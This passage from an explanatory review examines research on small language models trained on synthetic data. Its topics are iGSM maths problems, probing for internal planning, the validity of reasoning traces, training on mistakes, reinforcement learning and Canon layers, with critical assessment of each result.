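| Operations | 15 | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | 99.1% | 91.8% | 87.9% | 84.0% | 76.8% |
| Puduppully and colleagues | 98.3% | 77.0% | 68.1% | 53.2% | 39.7% |

The original paper reports 99.5% accuracy on hard problems with 21 operations and 84.3% on those with 32. Each figure is the best result across two training runs and two ways of generating text.

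Ye and colleagues infer that the model learned to reason and did not merely memorize templates. The evidence against memorization is strong, since the test templates never occurred in training and the test problems were longer than any training problem. The weakest premise is that solving longer problems shows a general skill. Longer solutions repeat the kinds of steps found in short ones, and the limit on stated quantities is the same in training and testing. The model could have learned a procedure that works well only near the lengths it was trained on.

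Length seems to affect the procedure. If the chance of an error in each operation stayed constant, accuracy of 99.1% at 15 operations would fall to about 98.6% at 23. It actually fell to 76.8%, so errors per operation became about 19 times as frequent. Accuracy fell even more steeply in the repeated run, and doubling that run's training raised accuracy at 23 operations only to 41.3%. Models therefore do generalize to somewhat longer problems, but how far is uncertain.

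It also occurs when iGSM problems are a tiny part of ordinary pretraining. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) replaced 0.09% of a 1.5-billion-parameter model's training data, about 180 million tokens, with iGSM problems. The model became much better at these problems than a comparable model trained without them. It also showed a small but statistically significant improvement on problems longer than any it had trained on. It was trained on roughly 200 times less iGSM text than the medium models of Ye and colleagues.

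### Traces without unneeded steps

The trained models almost never solved iGSM problems by calculating whatever they could until they reached the answer, although this method would solve every problem. In the worked problem, a model using it would start with either the ileum or the walrus, since the text gives both numbers directly. In the trained models' correct traces, the average number of unneeded quantities rounded to 0.00, even on problems with 32 operations.

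Ye and colleagues then kept the text of each problem but asked about a different quantity, which changes which quantities the solution needs. The average number of unneeded quantities per correct trace rose, but to no more than 0.44.

The researchers conclude that the model plans, because it has to know which quantities the answer depends on before it starts to write. People usually work this out on paper, reasoning backwards from the question. The training data contained only finished solutions, without this backward reasoning, so the model would have had to learn to do it internally.

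The weakest premise is that a model must select the quantities relevant to the question in order to write a short solution. Every training solution was as short as possible, and the generator built each problem around its question, so a model could instead learn to follow the chain of calculations that such problems always contain. Puduppully and colleagues have since tested this objection. Evidence from inside the model is therefore important for the claim that it plans.

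### Six questions for a probe

Ye and colleagues trained probes for six properties. A and B stand for any quantities in the problem:

| Property | Example from the worked problem |
|---|---|
| A is necessary for the answer | True of the ileum, false of the walrus |
| A depends on B, directly or through other quantities | The salivary glands depend on the ileum |
| The trace has already calculated A | After the first step, true only of the ileum |
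| The value of A, if known | After the first step, 18 for the ileum |
| A is ready, because all its inputs are known | Before the first step, true of the ileum and the walrus |
| A is both ready and necessary | Before the first step, true only of the ileum |

The researchers tested dependence at the end of the problem text, before the model had seen the question. They tested necessity after the model had read the question, and the other properties before the first step and after each later one.

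An ordinary probe chooses from a fixed list of answers, such as the parts of speech. These properties concern quantities that the problem names in words, and there are about 100,000 possible names. The researchers therefore developed a method they call V-probing, where V stands for "variable":

1. They cut off the text at the point they want to test.
2. They add the name of A, or the names of A and B, between special marker tokens.
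3. They run the text through the trained model and read the last layer's activations at the closing marker.
4. They train a linear classifier to predict the property from these activations.

The model has never seen text in this form, so its token vectors also get a small trainable adjustment. The adjustment has rank 8, which means it can change the vectors in only eight independent directions. All the other weights stay frozen.

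When the question came last, the probe for necessity was right 99.8% of the time on medium problems with 15 operations and 94.7% of the time on those with 23. High accuracy can mislead when a property is rare, because always answering "no" would be right 83% of the time for dependence and 92% for "ready and necessary". Ye and colleagues also reported accuracy separately for true and false cases for this reason, and the probe for dependence scored about 98% or more on both.

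### What the probe can learn by itself

The classifier and the adjusted token vectors might learn to solve the task without relying on what the model learned in pretraining. With GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the adjustment alone has roughly 400,000 trainable parameters, and the researchers trained each probe for 100,000 steps. As a control, they trained the same probes on a transformer with random weights. Accuracy was considerably lower than with the pretrained model, so the classifier and adjusted vectors can't explain the original results on their own.

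This control does not rule out that the trained model works out the property only when it reads the names of A and B. Those names pass through all of the model's layers, which can attend back to the problem. Random layers could not work out the property this way, so the control would give low accuracy whether or not the trained model had worked it out earlier. A high score shows that the trained model can supply the answer with little adjustment, but not that it had the answer before the probe named the quantities.

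Asking whether A depends on B is equivalent to asking whether B would be necessary if the question were about A. A model that normally reads the question last has practised working this out, so the dependence probe may simply present it with another question.

Results from models trained with the question first are harder to explain this way. These models never learned to accept a question after the problem, yet probes for dependence were nearly as accurate on them. A classifier could settle the matter if it received the identities of A and B separately and read only activations from before the names appear.

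### Dependencies that the question does not need

The probes for dependence and readiness also worked for quantities that the answer did not depend on, with at least 97% accuracy. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model works out all the dependencies in a problem, even before the question appears. They say this may be the first evidence of a language model learning a skill that isn't needed to fit its training data.

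Besides the timing of the calculation, the inference depends on training not rewarding this skill. When the question comes last, a model that has already worked out the dependencies has less to do after reading it, even though a solver could ignore the irrelevant ones. Even when the question comes first, the sentences are in random order, so a quantity that seems irrelevant may become necessary because of a later sentence and is worth tracking.

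The finding may therefore show that models learn useful intermediate calculations that don't appear in the solutions. That is still notable, but it is a weaker result than learning a skill that doesn't help in training. Like other probing results, the finding also doesn't show that the model uses the information.

### Mistakes that the probes share

Ye and colleagues also compared the probes' errors with the models' errors. They first examined correct traces that contained an unneeded quantity. They used problems with a changed question because such traces were otherwise too rare. When the question came last, the probe wrongly labelled 76% to 83% of these quantities as necessary on hard problems and 51% to 68% on medium ones, before the model had written its first step. Across all quantities in these problems, the probe was wrong only 4% to 10% of the time.

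When the model first tried to calculate a quantity too early in a trace that led to a wrong answer, the probe for "ready and necessary" had made the same mistake just before that step in 41% to 59% of cases, depending on problem length and question position. The probe's usual error rate was at most about 2%.

They conclude that many mistakes come from errors in the model's internal planning. The overlap is far too large to be chance, but about half of the premature steps did not show up in the probe. The figures also cover only known mistakes, so they don't show how well the probe would predict mistakes in advance. That would require knowing how often a quantity that the probe wrongly labels as necessary goes on to appear in the trace.

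The GPT-4 and GPT-4o models of spring 2024 made the same two kinds of mistake on iGSM problems. They calculated unneeded quantities, and they tried to calculate others before the inputs were known. Researchers outside OpenAI could not probe these models' activations, so they could compare only the visible errors.

### Depth and width

The number of layers made little difference to how many facts a model could store. For iGSM, it mattered much more. Ye and colleagues trained models with 4 to 20 layers in two sizes, with the larger ones about twice as big as the smaller ones. The table gives each model's average accuracy over all 26 test sets:

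| Layers | Smaller model: width | Accuracy | Larger model: width | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,344 | 72.2% | 1,920 | 68.6% |
| 8 | 960 | 90.3% | 1,344 | 91.3% |
| 12 | 768 | 91.9% | 1,088 | 92.1% |
| 16 | 640 | 92.5% | 960 | 95.0% |
| 20 | 576 | 94.0% | 832 | 94.7% |

Models with 16 or 20 layers easily beat a wider model with 4 layers. On hard problems with 32 operations and the question last, the model with 20 layers of width 576 solved 87.4%, and the one with 4 layers of width 1,920 solved 27.3%. The paper's introduction gives the model of width 576 as having 16 layers, but its list of models gives 20.

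To explain the advantage, the researchers probed each layer for whether a quantity is needed to answer the question. In the worked problem, the number of organs in the marsh depends directly on the number of organs in each manatee, which depends on the salivary glands. The probes detected necessary quantities close to the question in early layers and those several dependencies away in later layers. This suggests that the model works backwards from the question, layer by layer.

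The 4-layer model's results fit this account. When the question came first, the model's accuracy at 32 operations rose from 27.3% to 53.2%, perhaps because it could start working out what was necessary while reading the problem. Ye and colleagues add that a single layer may follow more than one link, so the number of links does not set a minimum number of layers. A model that wrote out its backward reasoning would also need fewer layers.

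The evidence is strong that 4 layers were too few under this training recipe. The evidence that the deeper models differ from one another is weaker, since they are only a few points apart. All the models used the same peak learning rate, which may have suited some shapes better than others. The wider 4-layer model did worse than the narrower one despite having about twice as many parameters, so part of its deficit may come from poor training settings. Tuning the learning rate for each shape would show how much of the gap is due to depth.

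## Whether right answers come with valid steps

Ye and colleagues counted a maths problem as solved only if every step was correct. This single score doesn't show when the answer is right but the steps are wrong, which matters to anyone who reads a model's steps to find out how it reached its answer. Puduppully and colleagues therefore scored answers and steps separately on iGSM problems.

### Four properties of a solution

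In the salt marsh problem from the previous section, the marsh has 21 manatees, each with 21 salivary glands and 18 ilea, and the answer modulo 23 is 14. A solution to it can have four different properties:

| Property | Meaning in this problem |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | The model answers 14 |
| Valid trace | Each step uses the right earlier quantities and computes them correctly |
| Minimal trace | The trace leaves out the walruses, which the answer doesn't depend on |
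| Faithful trace | The steps report the computation that produced the 14 |

If a problem requires adding the number of salivary glands to the number of manatees, a model that adds the number of ilea instead still gets the right total when there are 21 ilea and 21 salivary glands, but its trace is invalid. A trace that adds the right quantities but also records the two walruses in the estuary, which the total doesn't depend on, is valid but not minimal.

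A program can check the first three properties because the generator stores each problem's answer and dependency graph. The checker parses the trace, then confirms that every symbol is defined before it is used, that each step uses exactly the inputs in the graph, that the arithmetic is right, and that the last step defines the requested quantity. To test whether the trace is minimal, the checker counts the quantities in it that the answer doesn't depend on.

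The text alone can't show whether a trace is faithful, because the computation happens in the model's activations. A model could work out the answer, 14, while reading the problem, then write five valid steps that played no part in finding it.

The checker also ignores which operation combines the inputs, so a trace can pass with a wrong answer. In one case, the model used the right six quantities in its last step but multiplied the number of crocodiles by the bones in each lizard, and the number of lizards by the bones in each crocodile.

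### Correct answers with invalid traces

Puduppully and colleagues first trained a model with 124 million parameters on valid, minimal traces of up to 15 operations. They call this the clean model. They tested it on 4,096 problems at each level:

| Operations | 15 | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 98.8% | 83.3% | 77.8% | 67.8% | 58.0% |
| Share of correct answers with an invalid trace | 0.5% | 7.5% | 12.5% | 21.4% | 31.6% |

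A correct answer is therefore good evidence of a valid trace on problems like those in training, but much weaker evidence on longer ones.

The clean model is the one from the previous section that fell short of Ye and colleagues' results on long problems. Luck explains part of the gap, but the rest is unexplained. A second run by Puduppully and colleagues got only 47.3% of answers right at 23 operations, and Ye and colleagues reported the best of several results.

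The gap also limits how far the 31.6% applies. In all three clean runs by Puduppully and colleagues, between 29% and 32% of correct answers had invalid traces. Ye and colleagues' model solved 76.8% of the 23-operation problems with a valid trace, so at most 23% of its correct answers can have had invalid traces. A better-trained model would probably have a lower share than Puduppully and colleagues found.

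### How the answers survive

At 23 operations, 750 correct answers came with invalid traces. Of these traces, 366 had errors that a reader could find without looking at the problem, such as an undefined symbol. The other 384 looked sound, but almost all had a step with the wrong inputs.

In 234 of these traces, the wrong input or the step's result happened to have the right value. In another 119, a later multiplication by zero removed the error. Such coincidences are common in iGSM, where numbers run only from 0 to 22 and about 15% of problems have the answer 0. With larger numbers, more of these mistakes would lead to wrong answers, so fewer correct answers would have invalid traces, even if the model made just as many mistakes.

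### Swapped and shuffled traces

Puduppully and colleagues then changed the training traces to see how much their content matters. For the swapped version, they kept each problem's correct answer but gave it the trace of an unrelated problem. For the shuffled versions, they took the first 10% to 100% of the sentences in each trace and put all their tokens in random order. None of the resulting models ever produced a valid trace. The table shows how often their answers were correct:

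| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| 30% shuffled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| 50% shuffled | 93.5% | 42.9% | 18.4% | 15.0% |
| 100% shuffled | 66.6% | 4.8% | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| Swapped | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| No trace | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

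The swapped model could give the right answer after writing irrelevant steps. On a problem about the number of bones in a shark, it wrote three steps about canned peas and canned broth, then gave the correct answer, 11. Its 81.7% accuracy comes mostly from short problems. Nearly half of the test problems in the first column have at most four operations, and the model solved almost all of these. It solved 57% of those with nine operations and 30% of those with eleven. On problems longer than any in training, it did little better than always answering 0, which scores about 15%.

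The last row shows that the irrelevant steps did not help. A model that wrote no trace did better than the swapped model at every level in the table. Both models can apparently solve short problems internally but need useful written steps for long ones.

The models trained on shuffled traces did benefit from writing a trace. With 30% of sentences shuffled, the model solved 74.9% of problems with 15 operations, three times as many as the model without a trace. The shuffled block is unreadable, but it still contains names and numbers. In one example, the model took two correct values from the block and used them in well-formed later steps. The checker rejects any trace with such a block, so a trace can fail the validity test and still contain useful work.

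In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues had earlier run the swapping test on mazes, using traces that record the steps of a search algorithm. In one experiment, a model fine-tuned on swapped traces found correct paths in 98.0% of one set of test mazes, compared with 100% after training on correct traces. On another set, the figures were 76.6% and 99.3%. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), a position paper by Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, argues from such results that a consistent pattern in the training traces may matter more than their meaning.

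The iGSM results don't support that argument for long problems, where the swapped model failed and the clean model did not. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar mazes had a new layout but the same grid size, while longer iGSM problems require more sequential steps than a model can carry out without writing them down.

### Minimal traces and re-asked questions

To test whether minimal traces are evidence of planning, Puduppully and colleagues trained another model on traces that calculate every quantity in the problem. On 15-operation problems, 40.2% of its traces were minimal, compared with 99.9% for the clean model. Most of its minimal traces were for problems with no unnecessary quantities, which made up 37.8% of the total.

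This shows that minimal traces depend on the training data, but it doesn't rule out planning, because a model that learns from examples to leave out unneeded quantities still has to identify them. At 23 operations, two models that calculated everything answered 67.0% and 68.7% of problems correctly, while the three clean runs scored between 47.3% and 58.5%, possibly because the two models' longer training traces made long test problems less unfamiliar.

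Puduppully and colleagues also tested whether the model considers the question or just works towards the last quantity in the dependency graph, which every training question asks for. They did this in two ways:

- They added more irrelevant sentences but kept the original question. Only 0.4% to 1.3% of the correctly answered problems had a trace with an unneeded quantity.
- Like Ye and colleagues, they asked about a different quantity in the same text. At 20 operations, the share with an unneeded quantity rose from 0.4% to 3.7% in standard problems, and from 1.3% to 9.6% in those with more irrelevant sentences.

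Between 89% and 97% of the unneeded quantities the model calculated were steps towards the original answer, although such quantities made up only 18% to 28% of those available. The model therefore still tended to work towards that answer. But over 90% of its traces for correctly answered problems remained minimal after the question changed. A model that ignored the question would have calculated unneeded quantities far more often, so the result weakens the case that the model plans but does not overturn it.

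Puduppully and colleagues stress that they did not measure whether traces are faithful. A model may do useful reasoning internally even when its trace is invalid, and results from small models trained only on synthetic problems don't establish how reliable the traces of frontier models are. They still argue that people who monitor AI systems by reading their traces should not assume that traces that were valid on familiar tasks will remain trustworthy on harder ones.

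### Training on mistakes and corrections

The clean model's training data contained no examples of recovering from an error. In Part 2.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and his co-authors tested whether such examples help. The most common mistake on iGSM is to begin a step for a quantity whose inputs are still unknown. The model can't erase the quantity's name after writing it.

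They therefore inserted mistakes of this kind into the training solutions. Before each correct step, the generator sometimes inserts the name of a quantity that can't be calculated yet, followed by a marker that means "go back". The probability of this is fixed and called the retry rate. Several mistakes can occur in a row, so a retry rate of 0.5 gives an average of one mistake per correct step. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so a higher retry rate meant fewer training problems.

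The table shows the share of problems solved with every step correct, when the question came last:

| Retry rate | Medium, 23 operations | Hard, 32 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.7% | 84.0% |
| 0.05 | 83.9% | 86.9% |
| 0.1 | 90.6% | 87.2% |
| 0.2 | 91.6% | 91.7% |
| 0.4 | 90.6% | 94.8% |
| 0.5 | 93.6% | 93.9% |

Each figure is the best result across two training runs and two ways of generating text, so small differences between rows mean little. The overall gain is larger than the ten-point difference between Puduppully and colleagues' two runs, and it also appeared when the question came first.

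The models made few mistakes despite being trained on so many. At a retry rate of 0.2, they went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average, even on long problems. A correct step is still the most likely continuation in the data, and the models usually write the most likely one. Excluding the mistakes from the loss, so that the model never learned to predict them, made little difference.

Models trained on solutions without mistakes gained much less from two methods applied during generation. Beam search, which keeps several partial solutions and extends the most probable ones, hardly improved accuracy even when it kept 32. In the other method, a probe checks after each step whether the model has named a quantity too early. If so, the model returns to the end of the previous sentence and tries again, up to ten times per solution. This raised accuracy on problems with 23 operations only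 from 78% to 80%.

As described earlier, such probes miss many of the model's actual mistakes. A perfect detector, which is possible here because the dependency graph is known, improved accuracy much more. The model could therefore often find a correct step on another attempt if its mistake was detected.

Allen-Zhu and his co-authors conclude that the models learned to correct errors. The training may also have taught them to avoid errors, since each inserted mistake shows which quantities cannot be computed yet. Blocking the "go back" marker in the trained models would show how much of the gain depends on corrections.

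Inserting realistic mistakes requires knowing the dependency graph, which real maths texts don't provide. The researchers therefore tried a cruder method, in which a quantity from a later step of the correct solution is used as the intended mistake. Some of these quantities could already be calculated, so they aren't mistakes. At a retry rate of 0.2, accuracy on medium problems with 23 operations reached 91.0%, but at 0.5 it fell to 61.1%, well below that of the model trained without mistakes.

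### Why fine-tuning fell short

The same data helped much less when a model had already been pretrained on error-free solutions. The researchers used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that freezes the original weights and trains small additions to some of them. At a retry rate of 0.2, the smallest additions lowered accuracy on medium problems with 23 operations to 63.3%, and the largest raised it only to 78.8%. Training all the weights on as many tokens as in pretraining raised it to 88.3%.

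They conjecture that after a mistake, a model has to revise its internal calculations to find another step, and that learning to do this requires large changes to its weights. They did not examine those calculations. LoRA also left the feed-forward layers unchanged in this experiment, so the problem may be partly which weights it trained, and not only how much it could change them.

Full training succeeded, so a model can still learn the skill after pretraining. But adding the skill then took as much training as pretraining itself, so the main reason to include mistakes in pretraining is to avoid that extra training.

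### Reinforcement learning beyond the training range

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts rather than on mistakes that a generator wrote into the training data. The model writes several solutions to each problem, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring solutions more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this teaches new skills or only makes existing ones more reliable.

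In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained models with 100 million parameters on generated problems similar to iGSM's. The models first saw 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations, and were then trained with reinforcement learning on about 200,000 such problems from one range of difficulty. The researchers counted a solution only if its answer and all the required steps were correct. They measured how often a model succeeded on its first attempt and how often it succeeded at least once in 128 attempts.

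On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised the model's success rate on the first attempt but not within 128 attempts, so it only made the model more reliable. On longer problems, the success rate within 128 attempts rose by up to 42 percentage points when the model practised on problems with 11 to 14 operations, some of which the pretrained model could already solve, but not consistently. This practice also helped with problems of 15 to 20 operations, which the pretrained model almost never solved. Practising directly on problems with 17 to 20 operations helped little, because the model had almost no successful attempts to learn from.

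Success within 128 attempts is an imperfect test of a new skill, since a model that fails 128 times might succeed on the thousandth attempt. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) provides stronger evidence, using problems built from explicit rewriting rules. After reinforcement learning, models solved problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts. During training, the models first got better at single steps, then discovered shortcuts that combine several steps and reused them.

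*Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes another experiment, in which Yuan and colleagues first trained models on individual functions, such as f and g, but not on the combination f(g(x)). Reinforcement learning then helped the models learn to combine them. In both experiments, the new ability was a new way to use steps the models already knew.

### How much prior exposure it takes

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much pretraining data about a setting a model needs before reinforcement learning can help there. The pretraining data included zoo problems with 2 to 20 operations, but school problems with only two. Reinforcement learning then used equal numbers of zoo and school problems of all lengths.

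When school problems made up none or 0.1% of pretraining, the models did not learn to solve longer ones. When they made up 1%, the models learned to solve those with up to 20 operations. The researchers call this sparse exposure, but 1% of 10 billion tokens is 100 million. The experiment doesn't show whether the share or the number of tokens matters.

The threshold also depends on what the examples contain. In a separate experiment, school problems made up only 0.1% of pretraining but had 2 to 20 operations. The models improved on school problems even when reinforcement learning used only zoo problems. Models that had seen only two-operation school problems, at 1% of pretraining, improved little until school problems made up about 10% of the reinforcement learning data.

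*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) found a similar dependence on worked examples in four-digit multiplication. GPT-2 models pretrained only on short sequences without worked steps rarely learned to generalize through reinforcement learning, but models did so consistently when enough of the pretraining sequences included the steps.

Ordinary next-token training can also extend a model's range. Zhang and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with mid-training, an extra phase of next-token training on worked solutions, using the same total amount of computing. Both used mainly problems with 11 to 14 operations. On new problems in that range, mid-training alone or with a little reinforcement learning worked best. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, which were longer than any the model had practised, models did best when most of the computing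 went to reinforcement learning.

### Rewarding the steps as well as the answer

Rewarding only the final answer also reinforces invalid traces that happen to reach the right answer. Zhang and colleagues compared this reward with one that also counts how many steps are correct. Giving the steps 80% of the weight and the answer 20% worked well, as did rewarding an answer only if every step was correct. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, including the steps in the reward raised first-attempt accuracy by 4 to 5 percentage points and reduced structural errors in the solutions.

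Some of this gain is expected, because the test also required every step to be correct. Scoring answers separately, as Puduppully and colleagues did, would show whether the new reward produced more correct answers or mainly better traces for answers the model already got right.

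## Whether findings carry over to natural text

Zhang and colleagues could reward individual steps because their generator recorded the correct ones. Web text has no such record, and it differs from generated data in many other ways. Critics of synthetic data build an argument on these differences:

1. Natural text has properties that generators leave out.
2. Those properties change what a model learns.
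3. A result from a controlled universe therefore need not hold for a model trained on natural text.

This conclusion is compatible with many results carrying over to natural text. A particular result is more doubtful if the generator left out properties of natural text that affect it.

### Properties that generators leave out

A few words in natural text are very common and most are rare. By Zipf's law, the frequency of the r-th most common word is roughly proportional to 1/r, so the most common word appears about a thousand times as often as the thousandth. Natural text is also bursty, meaning that occurrences of a word cluster together. For example, a surname may be missing from most books but appear on every page of one.

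Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, found that in-context learning appeared when items came in bursts and many kinds of item were rare. It was stronger when an item's meaning changed from one context to another. When item frequencies followed a Zipf-like distribution, a single model could both learn from context and store items in its weights. Recurrent networks trained on the same kinds of data did not learn in context.

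Later experiments with Markov chains help explain this. Lepage and colleagues' models learned to estimate transition probabilities from context when stored transition tables were of little use. In natural text, much of what a model stores stays useful, so how fast induction heads form on random chains is a poor guide to how fast they form on web text.

Uneven frequencies also shortened a long plateau in *How do language models learn facts?* and removed one in Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta's grammars.

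Most generated facts and maths problems are unambiguous, with one referent for each name and one reading for each sentence. Generators can also produce more ambiguity than natural text has. Allen-Zhu and Li's hardest grammar was so ambiguous that small transformers couldn't learn it.

Natural text often gives the same information several times. "These two dogs bark" marks the plural on all four words. When Ravfogel and colleagues added suffixes for subjects and objects, the large differences between some word orders almost disappeared. Redundancy across documents matters even more for facts. If Allen-Zhu and Li had tested only models that read one fixed biography per person, they might have concluded that fine-tuning can't teach a model to answer questions about what it has read.

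Meaning tied to the world is the hardest property to add to synthetic text. Real facts constrain each other, but biography generators are designed to leave out most of these links. Success on iGSM problems, which need no common sense, doesn't show that a model can solve problems that require it.

Natural text also mixes many tasks and contains a lot of noise. When Gu and colleagues mixed biographies with web text, they found thresholds for learning facts that tests on biographies alone had not revealed. Junk biographies greatly reduced how much Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored after 100 exposures, but damaged strings made their grammar models more robust.

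There is therefore good evidence for the second premise, but most of it comes from controlled universes. Researchers can rarely make web text burstier without also changing its other properties. A critic who relies on this evidence has to accept that some findings from generated data apply to natural text. The objection is most useful when the critic names a property, because researchers can then add it to the generator and check whether the result changes.

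### A grammar estimated from real sentences

Researchers can also estimate the generator from natural text, which gives the synthetic language several of that text's properties at once. Jumelet and Zuidema started with parsed sentences that used 96 grammatical categories. A learning procedure split these into narrower ones, kept the splits that made the sentences considerably more probable, and merged the others back. After five rounds there were 718 categories.

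The narrower categories make up for some of what a context-free grammar can't express. A rule that a sentence consists of a noun phrase and a verb phrase doesn't capture the fact that dogs are more likely to bark than cats, but a grammar with separate categories for different kinds of noun and verb can capture some of these preferences.

The resulting grammar has a vocabulary of 54,497 words. About 2.2 million of its 2.5 million rules replace a category with a word, and the other 285,000 build phrases. Small models came close to the best possible predictions. The GPT-2 model's perplexity was about 5% above the optimum, and its log-probabilities accounted for 97% of the variation in the grammar's. DeBERTa, which fills in masked words, reached a perplexity of 71.1, 11% above the optimum of 63.9.

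Word frequencies in the generated sentences followed Zipf's law with almost the same parameters as in the original sentences. But the generated sentences were shorter on average, and the grammar only partly captured which words go together, so it produced sentences like "It met Calvin's lips and closed the wind."

The perplexities give a rough idea of how much structure the grammar lost. Even a perfect model would have a higher loss on the generated sentences than GPT-2 had on the original ones, by about two-thirds of a bit per word. The difference would be larger if GPT-2 had learned the original sentences perfectly. (Sentence lengths also differ between the two sets, so the comparison isn't exact.)

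The text also lacks burstiness across sentences. The grammar generates each sentence independently, so a name that appears in one sentence is no more likely to appear in the next. Earlier sentences therefore don't help a model trained on this text predict the current one. Data can have natural word frequencies but lack burstiness, which Chan and colleagues also found important for in-context learning.

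Jumelet and Zuidema also found that a probe could read parts of speech about equally well from the middle and upper layers of their DeBERTa. In BERT, a similar model trained on natural text, this information fades in the upper layers, which seem to represent the meaning of the whole sentence instead. Jumelet and Zuidema suggest that the generated text makes a model rely more on grammar. Their model had only eight layers and about 11 million parameters, so its size may also explain part of the difference.

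### Canon layers

Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models* tests whether findings carry over for a change to the transformer called a Canon layer. Allen-Zhu developed the layer using five synthetic tasks, which models had to answer without writing out any steps, and then tried it on web text.

| Task | Skill | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Depo | Reasoning depth | Follow up to 16 links between items listed in the text |
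| Brevo | Reasoning breadth | List everything that an item depends on, in a workable order |
| Capo | Knowledge capacity | Store biographies after 100 exposures |
| Mano | Knowledge manipulation | Evaluate a nested arithmetic expression modulo 23 |
| Lano | Language structure | Generate valid strings from an ambiguous grammar |

A transformer normally moves information between tokens only through attention. An induction head, for example, uses one attention layer just to copy each token into the next position. A Canon layer provides a direct route. It replaces each number x_t in a token's vector with

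x_t + w₀x_t + w₁x_{t−1} + w₂x_{t−2} + w₃x_{t−3},

where x_{t−1}, x_{t−2} and x_{t−3} are the corresponding numbers for the three preceding tokens, and the model learns the weights w. Allen-Zhu places Canon layers before and inside both the attention step and the feed-forward step. In models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, they add less than 0.2% to the total.

In a simple copying test, a one-layer transformer needed vectors of at least 128 numbers to copy 500 tokens. With Canon layers it needed only 16, the same as a two-layer transformer without them.

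Adding Canon layers often produced large gains on the five tasks. On one version of Depo, ordinary transformers were almost always wrong at four links, while those with Canon layers were right more than half the time at eight. Canon layers also let models solve Brevo and Mano problems about 30% larger with the same accuracy, and raised knowledge capacity by 10% to 15%.

Saving one attention layer can't explain such a large gain in depth. Allen-Zhu attributes the gain mainly to faster learning, and says that an ordinary transformer could reach similar accuracy with unlimited training. On natural text, a model with Canon layers should therefore learn more from the same number of tokens.

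### The predictions on web text

Part 4.1 included a first check, with models of 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens of web text. Canon layers clearly helped some weaker designs, such as transformers with no positional encoding, but not standard transformers. In Part 4.2, Allen-Zhu trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on at least ten times as much text.

Some of the predictions concern linear models, which replace attention over all earlier tokens with a memory of fixed size. The simplest, gated linear attention, lets old information decay as it adds new information. Gated DeltaNet also corrects what is already in the memory, and Mamba2 has a more elaborate update rule.

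| Prediction from the generated tasks | 100 billion tokens | 1 to 2 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Canon layers improve standard transformers | No clear gain | Gain in all eight matched pairs |
| With Canon layers, gated linear attention matches Gated DeltaNet | Matched, but within the noise | Within 0.3 points on a benchmark average |
| Linear models are worse at retrieving stated facts | Gap visible | Gap persists at 8 billion parameters |
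| Linear models learn multi-step retrieval more slowly | All models near chance | Nearly all models near chance |
| Canon layers never make a model worse | Most differences within the noise | Mamba2 got worse on one benchmark at 1.3 billion parameters |

For transformers, Canon layers raised the average score over 13 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.5 points, and the score on MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge and problem solving, by 1.3 to 2.9 points. At 8 billion parameters, the Canon models reached the ordinary transformer's final MMLU score with 28% fewer tokens. In the smaller settings, they needed 25% to 37% fewer.

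The retrieval gap was much larger. The text gave five people's birth years, separated by unrelated passages, and the model had to state one person's birth year. With 2,000 tokens of unrelated text, the best linear model with 8 billion parameters was right 68% of the time, compared with more than 97% for both transformers of that size.

The last row of the table shows a failed prediction. Part 4.1 states that adding Canon layers never hurts, but the smallest Mamba2 scored 2 to 3 points lower on MMLU with them throughout the second half of training. Allen-Zhu calls this a genuine regression, although the model's average over all 13 benchmarks did not change.

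The gain in reasoning depth, the most striking result on the generated tasks, remains unconfirmed on natural text. On questions that combine two stated facts, only the transformers with 8 billion parameters did clearly better than guessing (about 50% compared with 33%), and most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text were added. The runs therefore confirm that Canon layers help, but not that they help by deepening reasoning.

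Three features of the transformer comparison also limit what it shows:

- The Canon models applied positional encoding to only a quarter of the dimensions in each attention head, so the gain belongs to the combination of the two changes.
- Each model trained at two learning rates but with a fixed random seed, so the consistent wins don't measure how much the seed matters.
- The training text, Nemotron-CC, includes web pages that a language model has rewritten, so it isn't purely natural text.

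### How independent the test was

Allen-Zhu is the sole author of both papers and designed the tasks, layers and tests. He has published the code, results and trained transformers, so other researchers can check them.

It is also unclear whether every prediction came before the result that confirmed it. The first version of Part 4.1 appeared in May 2025, but Allen-Zhu added the Gated DeltaNet experiments in a later version. The published dates don't show whether he had seen results from the large runs by then.

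The idea that mixing neighbouring tokens helps was not new either. Mamba2 and the public code for gated linear attention already did this inside their memory layers, and the earlier transformer Primer did it inside attention. The generated tasks suggested where else to put such layers and how to keep training stable. The earlier models make the layers' success on natural text a little less surprising.

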